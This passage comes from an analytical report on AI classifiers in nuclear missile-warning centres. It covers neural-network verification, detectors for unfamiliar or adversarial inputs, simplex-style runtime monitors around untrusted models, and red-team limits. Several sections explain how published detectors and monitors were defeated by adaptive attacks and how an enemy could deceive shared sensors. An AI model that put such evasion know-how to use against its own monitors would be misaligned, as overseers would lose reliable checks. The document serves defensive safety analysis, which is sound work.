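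Rounding is therefore a small risk for an honestly trained warning model and a larger one if someone has tampered with it. An assurance argument already has to state the assumption that nobody has tampered with the model. Developers can also deal with rounding directly. Murray's certifier allows for it, and Jia and Rinard suggest networks that compute with whole numbers. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about their arithmetic. With any of these methods, the proof should name the hardware and software it covers, and the developer should recheck it when either changes.

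### Which conditions carry over to missile warning

**Few inputs with physical meaning.** Northrop's false-track filter is fairly close to ACAS Xu in this respect, since its inputs are dozens of measurements such as speed and altitude. But having dozens of inputs rather than five matters a great deal for quantisation. Five inputs with 100 possible values each give 10 billion combinations, and a computer testing a billion per second could check them all in ten seconds. Thirty inputs with only ten values each would take the same computer about 30 trillion years.

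Tools that reason about whole regions of inputs have less of this problem. One VNN-COMP test uses small networks that classify sentences from 30 numbers. Two tools settled all 1,080 of its checks within the limit of 20 seconds per check, and found that the property failed in 662. Each check covered only a limited region, but the result suggests 30 inputs are manageable.

A few reliable equations describe how an aircraft turns, and equally reliable ones describe a missile's flight after its engines stop, when gravity determines most of its path. But infrared satellites observe the earlier part of the flight, which depends on the engines, steering and fuel, and a rival state keeps many of those details secret. The defender also needs a model of how the exhaust plume looks to the sensor through different weather.

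A warning filter is easier to verify than ACAS Xu in one respect. An ACAS Xu advisory changes where the aircraft goes next, but a filter's label does not change the missile's path. A proof about the filter alone (an open-loop proof) could therefore establish that it never labels certain missiles as false alarms. This would not prove the whole warning system safe, because safety also depends on how operators and leaders respond to the label, and no equation describes their behaviour.

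Bak and Tran model an intruder that flies straight ahead, so no opponent shapes the inputs. They note that the system clearly cannot guarantee safety against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. Verification can still allow for an opponent, because a proof over every permitted manoeuvre holds whether the pilot is careless or hostile. Julian and Kochenderfer widened the ranges of acceleration and turn rate in their model until they could no longer guarantee safety, which showed how much freedom the aircraft could have. A warning developer could do the same with a missile's speed, angle of climb and engine burn time.

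Aircraft designers can set the manoeuvre limits according to what ordinary aircraft can do, but the developer of a warning system has to estimate what an enemy's missiles can do. The enemy has a reason to build a missile that exceeds that estimate.

Bak and Tran could specify failure with two measurements, a horizontal distance below 500 feet and no vertical separation. Their definition applies to any pair of aircraft, regardless of why they came so close, but missile warning has no comparable definition of failure.

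### What formula would define a missile attack?

Let *M* be the set of all missile launches and *W* the possible weather and other conditions. As before, *h*(*a*, *w*) stands for the data that event *a* produces in conditions *w*, and the classifier labels a track real if its score *s* is at least *t*. The requirement that it should never dismiss a missile is then:

for every *a* in *M* and every *w* in *W*, *s*(*h*(*a*, *w*)) ≥ *t*

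The formula looks complete, but a verifier cannot use it until someone describes *M* in terms of measurable quantities.

A missile could be defined by where it will land, so that a track is a threat if its speed and direction would carry it to the defended country. This works well for a ballistic missile whose engines have stopped. It is much less useful while the engines are burning, when infrared data matters most, because the missile could still land in many places. It also leaves out weapons that manoeuvre later in flight. A looser definition, covering any track that could still reach the country, would include many satellite launches and research rockets.

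If the definition worked, the warning centre could program it and would not need a classifier. ACAS Xu is different because its designers already had the answers and used networks to save memory. Northrop's filter learned from past examples of real and false tracks.

The examples could themselves serve as the specification. Clavière and colleagues point out that this is usual for neural networks, and that examples specify the right answer only at separate points. To cover the space between them, a developer has to assume that nearby tracks deserve the same label, and this leads back to robustness certificates, which cover only small regions.

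A developer might instead define a missile track as one that an experienced operator would call real, but nobody can search an operator's judgement for counterexamples. Training a second network to imitate the operator would make the search possible, but a filter proven to agree with that network would share any mistakes the network had learned.

The word "attack" is also difficult to specify, because it refers to a decision made by a foreign government. Accurate measurements of a rocket may not reveal whether anyone means it as a weapon, as with the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. A classifier's specification should therefore concern missiles and leave people with other information to judge whether there is an attack.

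### What a developer could still prove

These obstacles rule out a proof that a classifier recognises every missile attack, but narrower proofs are still possible. A developer could train a small network to filter out false tracks using a few features, such as speed, shape and altitude, and specify rules that any acceptable filter should obey. For example, the filter should never mark as false a track that climbs and accelerates within the range of a known type of missile. Another might be that, within a stated range, increasing only a track's speed should not make the filter rate it as less like a missile.

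Engineers already check rules of this kind. For VNN-COMP, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The specifications include monotonic rules, which require the estimate to move in a certain direction when a measurement changes, and rules that limit the estimate for certain ranges of measurements. Seven tools solved all 62 problems.

Such rules are sanity checks, to use Julian and Kochenderfer's term, but a warning developer would benefit greatly from knowing that a filter fails one. The ACAS Xu networks failed a quarter of the checks against their written properties. A verifier's counterexample would show the developer a specific missile-like track that the filter dismisses, before an enemy found it. If the checks took only minutes, the developer could repeat them after every retraining.

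The rules would cover the classifier but not the software that calculates its inputs. If an attacker's deception makes the tracking software report the wrong speed, the classifier can satisfy every rule and still dismiss a missile. The developer would need separate evidence that the calculated inputs stay close to the true values.

Quantisation would allow more thorough checks for a very small set of features. Six features with 20 possible values each give 64 million combinations, few enough for a computer to store the filter's answer to every one. The filter would then be a table, with no untested inputs. The developer could list every combination the filter marks as false and work backwards from each, as Bak and Tran did from collisions, to see whether any missile in a physical model could produce it.

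Rounding would make some real tracks indistinguishable from false ones, so the developer would have to let more false tracks through to avoid dismissing missiles. The filter might then fall short of Northrop's target of removing 80% of false tracks, though the developer could measure the loss on past data before deciding whether to round.

A table would also be easy for a thief to read, since it lists exactly which tracks the filter dismisses. If no missile could produce any of those tracks, an enemy would gain nothing from the list. But the defender could prove this only for the missiles in its model, and the enemy could use the list to design a missile outside the model that produces one of the dismissed tracks.

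## Detecting suspicious inputs and declining to classify them

A developer who cannot prove that a filter handles every track correctly might settle for one that detects the tracks it is likely to get wrong. The filter would leave those tracks unclassified and pass them to a person or another method, which researchers call abstention. It would need a detector, a program that gives each input a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

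A detector may be looking for adversarial examples or for out-of-distribution inputs, which are merely unlike the training data. A track can be either, both or neither:

| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody meant to fool the filter | A routine test of a well-known missile | The first test flight of a new missile |
| Someone meant to fool the filter | A well-known missile on an unremarkable path that the filter happens to label false | A new missile whose engines burn in a pattern chosen to look like a false track |

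In the lower left case, a detector of unfamiliar inputs has nothing to detect. The opposite mistake is to treat every altered input as unfamiliar. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for this, because it causes needless alarms when someone has slightly changed a familiar input.

### What the detectors measure

Many detectors flag inputs on which the classifier's own confidence is low. On a filter's scale of 0 to 1, a score of 0.97 is confident and 0.52 is nearly undecided, so the detector flags the second. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this measures doubt about which known class fits, not whether any of them does. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane that shares a feature separating cats from dogs.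 It may also have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a cat or dog.

Other detectors measure how far an input's features are from the average for each known class. Features are the numbers that the last hidden layer of a neural network produces for each input. The measurement allows for how much each feature normally varies, so if a feature typically varies by 2, a track that is 6 from the average counts as 3 away.

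Detection by feature distance fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by feature distance. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. A missile filter might likewise never learn to use the measurements that would expose a new decoy.

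Reconstruction error relies on a second network, which compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. After training on familiar tracks, the network should rebuild similar tracks well and strange ones badly. But it may also rebuild a strange track well if the track is made of familiar patterns. Models that estimate an input's probability have a related weakness. Li and colleagues cite cases in which such models rated unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones.

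A developer can also train several models and flag the inputs on which they disagree. But the models may make the same mistakes, as separately written programs do, and those inputs would not be flagged. Li and colleagues argue that neither combining models nor making them larger solves the basic problem that training a classifier to separate known classes does little to teach it what sets unknown ones apart.

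### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that a detector existed, and the second had full access to it. The third knew the type of detector and how it had been trained, but had to develop attacks on a substitute. The third most resembles a state that has read about a warning filter, though the state would probably know less about the training.

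Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six performed much worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. With full access to the detectors, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Attacks prepared on substitute models also worked.

One of the detectors added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a classifier of handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the new classifier directly, treating "adversarial" as one more class to avoid. Every attack succeeded, and the average change needed to an image, measured as straight-line distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

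Attacks on one detector can also work against others. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, which are patterns that an attacker adds to part of a scene. An attack designed to evade SpaNN also weakened other detectors, two of them far more than their developers' tests had suggested. SpaNN resisted the attack better than the other detectors did.

Some detectors instead look for signs that an attacker is searching for an input that fools the model. An attacker without a copy of the model usually has to submit many similar inputs, so a stateful detector stores recent inputs and flags the repetition. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that its detector completely stopped two standard attacks of this kind. Such a detector would be useful for a public online service, but a foreign state would search using its own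 imitation of the model, and the warning centre's detector would never receive those inputs.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Researchers took up detection partly because it seemed easier than classifying altered inputs correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that the two tasks are closely linked.

Suppose a detector is robust at distance *ε* around an ordinary input *x*. This means that it labels *x* correctly and that, for every input within *ε* of *x*, it either gives the correct label or rejects the input. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance *ε*/2:

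1. An attacker changes *x* by at most *ε*/2, producing *x*′. The classifier runs the detector on *x*′. If the detector gives a label, that label is correct, because *x*′ is within *ε* of *x*, and the classifier repeats it.
2. If the detector rejects *x*′, the classifier searches all the inputs within *ε*/2 of *x*′ for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because *x* itself is that close and the detector accepts it.
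3. The search may find some other input, *x*″. But *x*″ is at most *ε*/2 from *x*′, which is at most *ε*/2 from *x*, so *x*″ is within *ε* of *x*. The detector's label for *x*″ is therefore correct, and the classifier uses it.

For photographs, the search would take impractically long, but the construction needs no extra training data, and nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust just by using more computing power when they run. A surprisingly good detector therefore deserves as much scepticism as a surprisingly good classifier.

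Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claims implied 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks. The check still works with current figures. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 73.71% at 8/255, so a detector that scores higher at 16/255 would imply a new record for classifiers. If its developer does not mention the record, a weak test is a more likely explanation for the score than a real advance.

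Proven robustness results fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images to perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

The theorem does not show that any particular detector fails. It also applies only if distance is measured so that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure of a patch's size does not meet this condition. There may be no suitable measure for the ways a state could alter a missile's flight either. In that case the theorem does not apply, but the defender also loses the simplest way to state what the detector is robust to.

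### Learning to recognise the unfamiliar

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard even without an attacker, because the developer has no examples of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will receive. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied when it is possible. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

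If familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, detection generally cannot be learned. Suppose a new missile can produce the same track as a familiar false event. The best way to treat that track depends on how common each event is, but the training data cover only the false one. Even without overlap, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A filter that rounds its measurements to a grid would meet this condition, but rounding also makes overlap more likely.

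Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. If a gap of known width separates familiar from unfamiliar data, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. Without a gap or some other regularity, detection can be impossible even if the algorithm can request any amount of training data. In missile warning, an enemy has some control over whether there is a gap and a strong incentive to close it.

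Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the earlier results to AUROC and advised against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Recent tests support this advice. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. When each detector was set to flag 5% of familiar images, every combination of model and detector they tested accepted at least 51% of these unfamiliar photographs. On an easier set of plant photographs, the best detector accepted only 1.2%.

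When the researchers gave one model the names of the 522 things in the difficult photographs, it accepted only 6% of the photographs. The model could tell the images apart once it had a list of what to reject. A warning centre could list known decoys and natural events, but not weapons that a rival has kept secret.

Tuning a detector on known examples of suspicious inputs can even make it worse at detecting other kinds. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tuned detectors on samples from some unfamiliar datasets and tested them on others. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, one detector had an AUROC of 94.51% on new images from a dataset used for tuning, but 74.70% on datasets left out of the tuning. A score with no tuning reached 80.84%. A developer who staged some decoys and tuned a detector to catch them could likewise get a result that overstates how well it detects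 other decoys.

These tests involved no attacker. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) used adversarial training to build a more robust detector, then attacked it with changes of up to 8/255, both to make familiar inputs look unfamiliar and to make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The ordinary detector was trained on examples of outliers but not on attacks.

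| Attack | Ordinary detector | HALO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.63 | 83.44 |
| Make familiar images look unfamiliar | 0.37 | 66.86 |
| Make unfamiliar images look familiar | 0.18 | 67.51 |
| Both at once | 0.01 | 48.85 |

HALO is a large improvement, but under both attacks at once it does slightly worse than guessing. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) avoids retraining by adding noise to each input and measuring how much the suspicion score varies. At 8/255, its best version averaged about 59% against attacks in either direction. Those attacks targeted the underlying score, not the complete detector, so an adaptive attack might lower that figure.

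### What false flags cost

If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a warning centre's 6,500 tracks a month, the centre would get 65 false flags a month, or about two a day. At ten minutes each, they would take an analyst about 11 hours. At the 5% rate common in image tests, there would be 325 false flags, taking 54 hours. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for prompts meant to make language models misbehave, treats 1% as more realistic for deployment than 5% because false alarms take up analysts' time.

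The workload is manageable, but almost every flag would be false. If an enemy attempted one deception a month and the detector caught 90% of them, about one flag in 73 would be genuine. If the enemy attempted one in ten years, analysts would examine 7,800 false flags over that time with a 90% chance of seeing one genuine flag, and few would keep spending the full ten minutes on each.

As with certified accuracy, developers should report the flag rate for real launches separately, because flagging all five or six of them would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The overall rate may also change suddenly when a new satellite or software update alters the data. If it rose to 20%, the centre would get 43 flags a day.

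### Abstention in a warning centre

When a classifier declines to classify the hardest tracks, people have to assess them, and they have the least time to do so during an attack. An operator can spend ten minutes on a strange track on a quiet day, but in an attack the president may have only ten minutes in total, and the operator would have to start from a track that the software could not classify.

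A new type of missile should look unfamiliar, so a detector that flags it has worked correctly, but the detector may also flag an unusual industrial fire or a research rocket. A flag means that the filter's training data contained little like this track. The operator then has good reason to disregard the filter's label, but still does not know whether the track is a missile.

An enemy could also deliberately make the classifier abstain. Tramèr's definition of a robust detector does not rule this out, because a detector can reject every altered input and still count as robust. HALO's results show that an attacker can easily make familiar images look unfamiliar to an ordinary detector. A state could stage odd heat sources for months until operators grew used to the flags, or stage hundreds on the day of a strike. At ten minutes each, 300 flagged events would take 50 hours of analysts' time,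 and the real missiles would be among the events awaiting review.

Supporters of abstention can reply that a flag does little harm if the software suppresses nothing and other sensors keep working. According to Stengel, Northrop's filter hides no tracks, so abstention would only put a track back where it would have been without the filter. Even if an enemy made the filter abstain on everything, operators would face the usual 217 tracks a day plus the staged events, which they would have had to examine anyway. The radars would still provide a separate check.

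This reply is convincing as long as the centre can still sort every track unaided. If the centre has cut staff because the filter saves time, or if operators have lost practice, an enemy who makes the filter abstain on many tracks at once can overload the centre in a way that was not possible before the filter was introduced. Switching to a trusted backup would help only if the backup could handle the same surge. The centre should therefore plan its shifts for days when the filter classifies nothing. Abstention should only remove a "false" label from a track, never add one.

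## Runtime safeguards around an untrusted model

A developer can also accept that a model will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm its errors can do. In runtime assurance, a simple trusted monitor checks an untrusted component and switches to a trusted backup when that component crosses a limit. The design does not depend on the model being right, so it works the same way whether an error is accidental or caused by an attacker. Runtime assurance has saved lives in aviation, but it requires a safe fallback action, and missile warning has no obvious one.

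### How the simplex architecture works

The best-known version is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. In a later paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explained the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. The fast program rearranges the list, while a small verified program prevents it from changing, adding or deleting any item and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

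Controlling a vehicle is harder, because there may be no way to check whether a command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. One cycle works like this:

1. Sensors measure the vehicle's state, such as its height and speed.
2. The advanced controller, which nobody has verified, proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and checks whether the backup could recover from it.
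4. If the backup could recover, the switch passes the command on. If not, the backup takes control.

The Boeing 777 follows a similar principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its backup uses control rules from the 747 that, by Sha's account, had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle.

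A simplex design can guarantee safety only under four conditions:

- Something simpler than the advanced component can measure the danger.
- A safe state exists, and the backup can reach it.
- The switch happens early enough for the backup to work.
- The backup is trustworthy, and faults in the advanced component cannot corrupt it or the monitor.

Aviation has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe in advance, and one of its worked examples is an autopilot that uses machine learning. The monitor, switch and backup must still meet the level of assurance required by a safety assessment. ASTM cautions that the architecture may not suit every use.

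### A fighter that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), installed on many F-16 fighters and on the F-35, meets the four conditions well. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be unconscious or disoriented. When the system predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

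The danger of hitting the ground is easy to calculate. A monitor needs only to compare the height a pull-up would use, plus a safety margin, with the height remaining. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) reconstructs the last moments before an F-16 crashed in Michigan in December 2020. At one point the aircraft was 7,500 feet above sea level, diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate pull-up at four times the force of gravity would have used 3,500 to 4,000 feet.

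The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to the laboratory, flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The saves are good evidence that the design works in service, but they do not give a failure rate because neither count includes times when the system should have acted and did not.

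One such occasion came in May 2023, when an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that crash found that the fault had corrupted the navigation data and that Auto GCAS had also failed. The pilot ejected safely. The Michigan aircraft had no Auto GCAS, only an older function that warns the pilot to pull up. That function relied on a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which cannot measure height properly in extreme attitudes. The dive stayed outside the altimeter's range until impact, so the pilot, who died, would have received no warning.

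In both crashes the monitor lacked good data when the pilot needed it, although nobody was trying to defeat the monitor. An enemy attacking a warning system would try to create the same situation.

### Simplex designs around learned components

Engineers have recently built similar safeguards around learned models. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes two such systems and notes that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes basing the switch on reachability analysis, which calculates, in time to act, the states a vehicle could enter next.

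*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) puts a safety layer around a learned driving model in a simulator. The layer uses lidar and an ordinary geometric program. Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. The program does not identify what the obstacle is.

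The researchers imitated a model that had missed an obstacle by recording its driving on an empty road and replaying the same commands with an obstacle in the way. The unprotected car crashed in all ten runs. With the safety layer, it never crashed but also never finished the route, because the layer's only safe action was a full stop. When the obstacle was in the next lane, an earlier version of the layer needlessly stopped the car in nine runs out of ten. A new version that also used the model's lane detection let the car finish seven.

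The test did not depend on why the model missed the obstacle, so the result should hold for an attack on the model as well as an accident. But Bansal and colleagues assume that every sensor works and no obstacle moves towards the car, and they leave hostile road users as an open problem.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address the same excess of caution in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A monitor can allow only states from which the backup can recover, so a limited backup leaves the advanced controller little freedom. Their design has several backups and determines during operation which of them could recover from the current state. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected against the errors of a controller trained by copying examples.

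These results support using runtime assurance with learned models. They come from vehicles, though, which can usually stop, turn away or climb.

### Missile warning has no safe state

A nuclear warning system has no default as safe as stopping is for a car, where a needless stop usually causes only a delay. Leaders may lose the few minutes they have to respond if the system defaults to "no attack" while missiles are in flight, and they may start a nuclear war if it defaults to "attack" when there is none.

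An enemy who can make the monitor switch to a fixed default can also choose when the system gives that answer. A default of "no attack" would be most useful to the enemy on the day of a strike, and a default of "attack" would be useful to a third party that wanted to start a war.

A better default is to report that confidence in the system has degraded and that the centre should return to conventional processing and people, without making any claim about an attack. The centre then stops using the model, and operators work from the tracks that the older software produces. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the backup, though it is far from certain that operators could do so during an attack.

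This default is safe only in the sense that it leaves the centre no worse off than it was without the model, provided the older software and the operators are as good as before. A fighter is out of danger once it has pulled up, but a missile keeps flying while operators sort through tracks. The default avoids a wrong answer but doesn't provide a right one, and leaders may still have to decide within minutes.

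In a crisis, the message "confidence degraded" could also alarm leaders, who might read it as a sign that an enemy was interfering with the sensors before a strike. In the message, the centre should therefore name the component it has switched off and state whether the satellites and radars are still working.

The monitor also needs a rule for when to switch from the model to the operators. It cannot measure whether an attack is under way, but it could measure whether the operators are still able to take over. Suppose four operators each need ten seconds for a first look at a track, so together they can look at 120 tracks in five minutes. If they have been putting off the tracks that the model rates as doubtful, the monitor can count the backlog and alert them to clear it before it reaches 120. Counting tracks is much simpler than recognising missiles. But if an enemy stages 300 events within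 a minute, the backlog passes 120 almost at once, and no switch could come early enough.

### Ranking tracks without deleting them

Northrop's filter, which marks doubtful tracks without hiding them, could operate under stricter limits than a backlog count. Ordinary code could enforce the rule against hiding tracks and add others:

1. The conventional software forms the tracks and keeps the master list. The model receives a copy and returns only an order in which to view them.
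2. A small program checks that the order includes every track exactly once, as in Sha's sorting example. If the order is incomplete or late, the centre ignores it. Operators always see the data from the master list.
3. The screen alternates between the next track in the model's order and one drawn at random from the rest.
4. A separate program calculates each track's speed and acceleration. If the track moves as a missile would, the program puts it at the top. It can move a track up but never down.
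5. The stated confidence in an attack starts low, and the model cannot raise it. It rises only when separate code matches the infrared track to a radar track.

The random draws are necessary because a track at the bottom of a long list is almost as well hidden as a deleted one. Suppose an enemy launches 100 missiles, stages 300 other events, and makes the model rank all the missiles last. An operator who followed the model's order and spent ten seconds on each track would take 50 minutes to reach the first missile, longer than its flight. If every other track were drawn at random, the operator would reach a missile at about the eighth track on average, after 80 seconds.

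The random draws help much less in finding a single missile. If it were hidden among 300 staged events, one operator would reach it at about the 200th event on average, after 33 minutes. The draws also take half of the operators' attention, so the filter would save less work than Northrop intends. The needless stops in the driving tests are the same kind of drawback.

The physics check can do more with a single missile. To travel 10,000 kilometres, a ballistic missile needs a speed of about seven kilometres per second when its engines stop, while an industrial fire does not move. The check would also flag research rockets and satellite launches, which operators should look at anyway. It cannot work immediately after launch, because a missile starts slowly. One infrared satellite measures direction but not distance, so the program would need a second satellite or an assumption about the flight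 path.

Requiring a radar match would keep the software's stated confidence low for about the first ten minutes of an intercontinental attack, until the radars detected the missiles. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might nearly reach its target in that time. The rule should therefore limit only the confidence that the software reports. Operators should still pass on an infrared warning immediately, and commanders should remain free to weigh it with other intelligence.

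| Failure | Effect of the design |
|---|---|
| The model ranks a real missile last | The missile stays on the list, and the physics check or a random draw may bring it up |
| The model stops working or omits a track | The centre ignores the model's order |
| The model ranks a harmless event first | Operators look at it sooner, but the stated confidence does not rise |
| The infrared sensor never detects the launch | None, because there is no track to rank |
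| An enemy deceives both infrared satellites and radars | None, because the stated confidence rises as it would in a real attack |
| Both kinds of sensor correctly detect a research rocket | None, because the error lies in the inference that it is a weapon |

### When the monitor reads the same deceived sensor

The design works better against errors in the model than against deception of the sensor, because the physics check relies on the same infrared data as the model. If an enemy makes a missile's plume look slow or stationary to the satellite, the model may rank the track last and the check may leave it there. A statistical detector of unusual inputs would not solve this, since it would use the same data.

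Bansal and colleagues prove a related result about software. Their monitor can use the output of another learned function only if that function does not also provide input to the model being monitored. Otherwise, one fault can mislead both. If the shared function has failed and the model is wrong, the chance of a system failure is *f*₁ × *f*₃, where *f*₁ is the chance that the model's error would cause a failure if nothing stopped it, and *f*₃ is the chance that the shared fault also misleads the monitor. If each is 0.1, the chance of a system failure is 1%. An enemy would look for a deception that makes both probabilities close to 1.

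In missile warning, the model and the physics check share the software that calculates a track's speed and altitude, so the physics check should do its own calculation from the raw detections. It would still depend on the same satellite as the model. A radar with its own processing would be a much more independent monitor, but it would have no data early in the flight.

### Backups that decay through disuse

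A backup can also become untrustworthy while nobody is using it. If engineers retrain the model to cope with more sensitive sensors but neglect the conventional software, switching to the backup could overwhelm operators with false tracks. F3269 may make such neglect more likely, because it lets developers upgrade the untrusted function with few changes to the system's approval. The centre should run both kinds of processing on live data every day and regularly have staff work shifts without the model.

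Even a maintained backup can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16 crashed in December 2023 after its navigation system and the backup both failed. A warning centre's conventional software should therefore have its own computers and power supply.

Warning crews' drills should also include data that are wrong but look normal, since a successful deception would look much like that to them. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the pilot in the May 2023 crash had trained for instruments that froze or failed, but never for instruments that kept working and were inaccurate. In that crash, the main horizon display kept moving as the pilot steered, but it was wrong and gave no sign of a fault. The standby display showed something different, and the pilot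 could not work out which way was up.

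## What red teams can and cannot show about a state adversary

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. At a warning centre, it could target the false-track filter, the detector that flags unfamiliar tracks, or the physics check that moves missile-like tracks up an operator's list. Each depends on assumptions about what an enemy can do, and a red team may try attacks the designers never considered.

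A red team that gets the filter to mark a missile as doubtful has shown that the weakness exists, and the owner can replay the attack to confirm it. If the team fails, the owner learns only that this team found no way to do this with the time, access and ideas it had.

How much a failure should reassure the owner depends on how good the team is. Suppose the owner thinks there is an 80% chance that the filter has a weakness an enemy could use, and that the team would find such a weakness with probability *q*. After a failed attack, the chance that the weakness exists is

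0.8(1 − *q*) / (0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2)

The chance drops from 80% to 29% for an excellent team (*q* = 0.9), but only to 76% for a weak one (*q* = 0.2).

The owner can partly measure *q* by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the filter and counting how many the team finds. But the owner can plant only weaknesses it has thought of. These are probably easier to find than the ones a rival would spend years looking for, so the measured *q* is likely too high.

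### What government testers found

The best public evidence on government red teams concerns computer intrusion, which is a different problem from deceiving a sensor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed major weapon programmes that underwent operational testing between 2012 and 2017. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that nearly all of them had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

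Many programme officials still told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers had design information that an enemy would lack. Testers and National Security Agency officials replied that enemies do not face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps testers imitate a more capable attacker.

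For missile warning, the limits of the tests GAO described are more relevant than the results, which do not measure how often a red team would beat a track classifier. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system, whereas officials said a determined adversary could take months or years. The testers mostly imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. In some tests they could not attack a contractor's network or attack through classified networks. GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

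Owners did not always learn from successful attacks, or even notice them. One programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the next team used the same vulnerabilities to take control. Another team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. A warning crew that sees hundreds of false tracks for every real one could just as easily mistake a successful deception for a routine event.

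### Capacity and realism since then

The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Breaking Defense (2022) reported the office's finding that red teams were overstretched and that tests lacked realistic threats. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) again called for more resources for the teams, which were finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there.

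That difficulty could mean that the defences had improved or that the teams had fallen behind, and failed attacks alone cannot show which. According to MeriTalk, an earlier annual report from the office similarly found that some systems had become harder to penetrate, but judged that the improvements were not outpacing foreign attackers.

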